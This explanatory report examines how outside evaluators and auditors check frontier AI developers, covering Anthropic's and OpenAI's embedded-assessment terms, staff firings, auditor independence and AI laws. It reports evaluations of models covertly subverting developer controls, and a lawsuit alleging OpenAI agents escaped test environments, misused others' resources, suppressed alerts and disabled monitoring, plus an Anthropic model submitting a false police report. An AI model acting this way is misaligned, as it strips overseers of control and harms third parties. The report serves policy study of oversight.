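In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

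Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Evaluators did not have that right to disclose redactions in OpenAI's monitoring exercise with METR and Redwood that summer.

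In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter demanding minimum conditions for outside assessments. It called for assessors to control their findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. Staff may be more candid in private than with a manager listening. A late report may be of little use if the company has already replaced the model.

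METR also proposed a method for assessing whether unreleased models act against their developers' intentions. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, it wrote that assessors should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

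METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, which Reuters describes as follows:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the assessor can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting with a limited engagement is a sensible way to build trust with a new assessor, but it also means the assessor writes its first report, which Anthropic must approve, while hoping Anthropic will grant it more access and freedom to publish.

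The restriction on architecture could be important, because METR relied partly on such information when it judged models' written reasoning in its pilot study of four companies. An assessor without that information would have to rely more on experiments or on the developer's word. But according to CNA, the redactions cover only "certain" architecture details, so METR may still learn enough.

The publication terms are strong compared with those of earlier assessments. An assessor can publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes and can tell readers when a redaction has weakened the evidence for it.

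### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic and give assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study AI models' behaviour or inner workings.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the needs of each assessment. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. OpenAI's descriptions of the individual projects, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower:

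| Assessor | Task | Access OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | For the first stage, selected models and versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records |
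| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misalignment after training | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, safety documents, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internal activity | Use of Goodfire's own platform to analyse model internals |

OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two still have to settle its scope. Within the training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

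Goodfire's work is the least like an outside assessment. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought the project looked like contract work. If OpenAI directs the work, it would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions, though it could still make the models safer.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which limits what the public can learn about models it cannot otherwise examine.

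#### Apollo's terms

Apollo has disclosed its conditions in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. On 1 October, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had set out these questions as four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently. The project therefore combines verification with a judgement about whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring are strong enough.

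Apollo Research got less access in its pilot with OpenAI than it had asked for. In September, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that assessors need access equivalent to an employee's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because they might be unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

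Similar limits apply to Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that one of OpenAI's monitors was off for a week, Apollo might check the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by people who may be wrong, but it may also keep the public from hearing about a true statement that no records support.

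#### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the projects were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company may well stay silent.

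Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Such messages are candid, and assessors could learn from them about issues they wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. Some messages are personal or legally sensitive, so a developer has some reason to restrict access, but it could still give assessors selected channels.

Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of an assessor's team. Mowshowitz noted that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but he welcomed the programme as useful work by credible organisations.

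OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can seek official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true within each project, but employee-like access would also let an assessor follow a problem beyond it.

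METR takes part in both programmes. It can examine Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, while its agreed work at OpenAI so far covers one training run. The publication terms differ less, at least for Apollo, which can also tell readers about redactions.

### Employees who talk to assessors

OpenAI's rules about staff drew more attention because the company had recently fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

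Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

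OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It also said that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give more specific reasons for the firings.

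Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the evidence. OpenAI may have found serious breaches that it cannot describe without revealing secrets or private employment matters. But the dismissals could make staff less candid even if OpenAI acted properly, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC (2026) that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones.

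A developer could reduce employees' fear of talking to assessors by publishing in advance what they may say. It could also let someone outside the company review the case before it punishes an employee for talking to an assessor. Without such protections, employees may be unwilling to say anything useful, even if the assessor has a right to interview them.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the assessors in their programmes. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that control over access gives developers leverage over what evaluators report.

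Payment can add to this leverage. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. According to CNBC, Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, directly, but thinks that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it does accept free access and model usage. It relies on donors, and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. Donations keep METR from depending on a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer to give it access.

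Enron's collapse in December 2001 is a well-known warning from financial auditing. The American energy company had hidden large debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The fees do not prove that Andersen knowingly went easy on Enron, but Andersen risked losing both the audit and the other work if it challenged the accounts.

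After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the American public companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the power to hire and pay the auditor, and made members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at the client. The company still pays for the audit. Paying for AI assessments from a common pool would go further, particularly if an independent body held the money and chose the assessors. If developers paid into the pool but chose their own assessors, the assessors would still have a reason to please them.

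OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. The length and purpose of these periods matter because they can keep an assessor from taking secrets to a rival or softening a report in the hope of a job with the developer. Financial ties between organisations need attention too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

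### When a developer refuses evidence

An assessor cannot always force a developer to hand over a record, but it can refuse to give a clean conclusion. Under international auditing standards, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must consider how much the missing material could matter. If it could hide a significant error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says the accounts are fair except for the possible effects on that part. If the effects could be both significant and widespread, the auditor disclaims, or declines to give, an opinion.

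An AI assessor could do the same. Suppose Apollo examined records from OpenAI's internal use of a model, but OpenAI withheld one team's records. Apollo could report that it found no attempted subversion but could not examine that team's use. If OpenAI withheld most of the records, Apollo should say that it has no basis for a conclusion about internal use, rather than that it "found no evidence" of subversion, which readers would probably take as reassurance.

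An assessor's refusal to endorse a claim it cannot verify can be its most valuable finding. In April 2020, the accounting firm KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the income that the German payments company Wirecard claimed to earn through outside partners, partly because it lacked the necessary documents. In June, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve its accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

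A developer may have a legitimate reason to refuse evidence, so a qualified opinion or disclaimer does not imply fraud. But the developer must then go without a clean report, so it bears part of the burden of its secrecy. This works only if the assessor has a contractual right to disclose the refusal. Apollo has this right, but METR and Redwood lacked it for redactions in the monitoring exercise. Going without a clean report must also have real consequences for the developer. Investors and lenders may abandon a listed company that cannot produce audited accounts, but an AI developer can usually release its next model even if the assessor could not reach a conclusion.

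## What do laws and public agreements require assessors to check?

As of early December 2026, none of the AI laws described here requires a developer to hire an independent auditor, although Illinois will from 2028. Until then, an assessor's access depends mostly on what the developer agrees to. Some of the laws punish false statements about safety, and European Union officials can demand documents and test models themselves. The table also includes two laws, one on hiring tools and one on online platforms, because auditors have already worked under both.

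| Instrument | Type of check | Who does the checking | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mostly verification | The state's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Both, but voluntary | Organisations that the state designates | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Neither; it creates a register of auditors | Auditors on the register | Signed |
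| Illinois SB 315 | An annual audit | Independent auditors | Audits start in 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mostly verification | A new state office and the attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Both | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly evaluation | Outside evaluators whom the developer appoints | Voluntary |
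| White House Accord | An external audit | An auditor for each company | Voluntary |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Measurement without a pass mark | Auditors whom employers or software vendors hire | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Both | Auditors whom the platforms hire | Audits every year |

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

SB 53 gives legal force to the safety frameworks that developers used to publish voluntarily. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires each of them to publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model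 used inside the company will get around oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

An assessor can verify whether a developer followed its framework, but the state sets no required level of safety for models, so a developer that promises little can comply easily. The legislature stated in the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

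SB 53 gives outside assessors no right of access. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and the report published with each new model must state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently satisfy the second requirement by reporting that none were involved. The state receives only summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original text for five years, which could help a later investigator who has the power to demand it.

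The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its framework, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a grading error led a developer to publish an inflated test result, an assessor could show that the result was false, but the developer might still avoid a penalty if the mistake was honest and reasonable.

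PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that only the attorney general can sue to recover it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53. Her office said that large developers must publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Developers that fail to report, or that make false statements, face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess the developers and publish annual reports. The new office could evaluate companies as well as verify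 their statements, but if it relies mainly on what they submit, it will have to take much of that information on trust, as the Future of Life Institute does.

### Auditors in California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that prepare for audits but do not require them. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", though much of their work would be evaluation. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation qualifies through its expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The law also defines a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor would have to verify that a control exists and then evaluate whether it meets the legal requirement.

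The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria for designating organisations. It must consider whether an organisation is free from the control of the company it assesses. An organisation may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations, taking account of conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and material misrepresentations in audit reports.

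All these rules apply to the auditor. SB 813 explicitly says that developers don't have to hire one, and it doesn't give designated organisations a right of access to models, documents or staff. The organisations must report annually on their own methods, funding and governance, but they don't have to report what they found at particular companies.

Developers may still want an audit in case they are sued. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would still need to look at the auditor's findings, because a company can do badly in a proper audit.

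The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A register can help a customer reject an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot show whether a particular audit was thorough.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Yearly audits are better suited to checking a company's practices than its models, because a developer may release several models between audits. The value of these audits will depend heavily on the auditors' criteria and access. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework will have better evidence than a reader of SB 53 disclosures, but will still be using a standard that the company wrote.

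### European powers and two voluntary agreements

The EU's AI Act provides much stronger access. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce their "systemic" risks (those serious enough to affect the whole EU market), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Officials can then verify a published claim against the records behind it. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and the Commission can request access to the model through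 its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

A developer that refuses such a request, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Experts whom the Commission appoints do not need to please the developer to be invited back. However, the Commission may choose when to use these powers, and the Act does not require it to examine every model. The Act also sets no numerical limit on systemic risk, so the evaluators would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

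Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, and use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not settle what that means. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to fill this gap. Without such levels, a developer might consider black-box access appropriate for a model that the evaluator wants to fine-tune.

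A developer can depart from the Code without breaching the Act, but it then has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, and the Commission can still investigate. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is not backed by law and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could use it to verify that the controls exist and to evaluate how well they work, but would have no legal right to the necessary records. A company that broke the accord would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with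 the government. The embedded assessment programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are also voluntary, though their contracts give assessors specific terms to rely on.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government can also examine a developer through an investigation and a lawsuit. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

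The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company did not learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state further alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies.

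A court would have to verify these alleged assurances much as an assessor would, by comparing them with the alerts, logs and policies from the time. A single unwatched test would contradict a promise of "constant oversight", but a promise of "robust" monitoring is harder to check because people can disagree about what counts as robust.

The allegations about conduct require an evaluation. The state argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards its public models have during training and experiments. Removing safeguards for a test makes the security of the test environment much more important, though it isn't wrong in itself. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social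 value. The court would have to weigh the two without any agreed measure of how secure such tests should be.

According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The state also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Regulators are entitled to use such admissions, but quoting a developer's reports against it gives it a reason to publish less next time, unless the law requires it to publish.

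Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office considers the full scope of the problem unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. If this account is right, a state with subpoena powers learned less about the company's agents than METR and Redwood Research did in six days at OpenAI. A subpoena creates a legal duty to answer, but investigators may have to go to court to enforce it.

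OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In his statement to the Associated Press, he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. He objected that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

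That objection has some force. In a separate complaint dated 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups make claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. They cite incidents at more than one company, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. But problems at other companies do not settle whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true.

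The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance. Neither law requires a developer to have published a safety framework, so the state can challenge statements and conduct that a framework does not mention. It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court found that both named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but the changes it orders could well matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. No court has ruled on the allegations.

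### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 allows an employer to use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects, or gives high scores to, people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

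The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) ÷ (selection rate of the most-selected group).

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. US federal guidelines on hiring have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor therefore has to calculate the ratio but doesn't have to decide whether it is acceptable. The law also doesn't require the auditor to calculate ratios for age or disability, or to test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

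Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (about 5%) and 13 notices to candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition, and outsiders cannot see how they make hiring decisions. A missing report could therefore mean that an employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Laws on AI developers can partly avoid this problem by defining their scope in terms that are easier to check, as SB 53 does with revenue.

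The city did little to find out which explanation was right. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) criticised the city's consumer and worker protection department for relying on complaints, of which it had received only two. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors tested how the city's 311 helpline handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. With such weak enforcement, the fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation probably did little to deter employers.

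Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed, according to the 16 experts and practitioners whom Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024). The law places its duties on employers, but the companies that sell the tools often hold the data, and auditors have no right to demand it from them. Even an honest auditor may have to calculate the ratios from whatever data the employer or vendor provides, and an error in that data can make a biased tool look fair. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

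### The EU's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give auditors all relevant data, let them onto their premises and answer their questions, and they must not hamper the audit or unduly influence it. With the same rights, someone assessing an AI developer could ask to see a complete log or question an engineer without first negotiating permission.

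The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and kept any commitments it made under the related codes of conduct. They give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they could not examine something, they must explain why in the report. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but must justify doing so and describe what it will do instead. The Commission receives the report and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, though a negative opinion is not itself a penalty.

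The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, which may hope to win the contract again. Article 37 limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result. The auditor also cannot sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform can remove confidential information from the published report, so the public sees less than the Commission.

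Auditors with access to every relevant record must still decide what counts as good enough. This is easy for some duties, such as publishing a contact address for users, but harder for broad ones, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform creates. Two competent auditors could look at the same records and disagree about whether a platform's measures are effective enough. The Commission's rules for these audits require platforms to give auditors any benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. An auditor without a better benchmark might adopt one of these, and would then be judging the company partly by its own standard.
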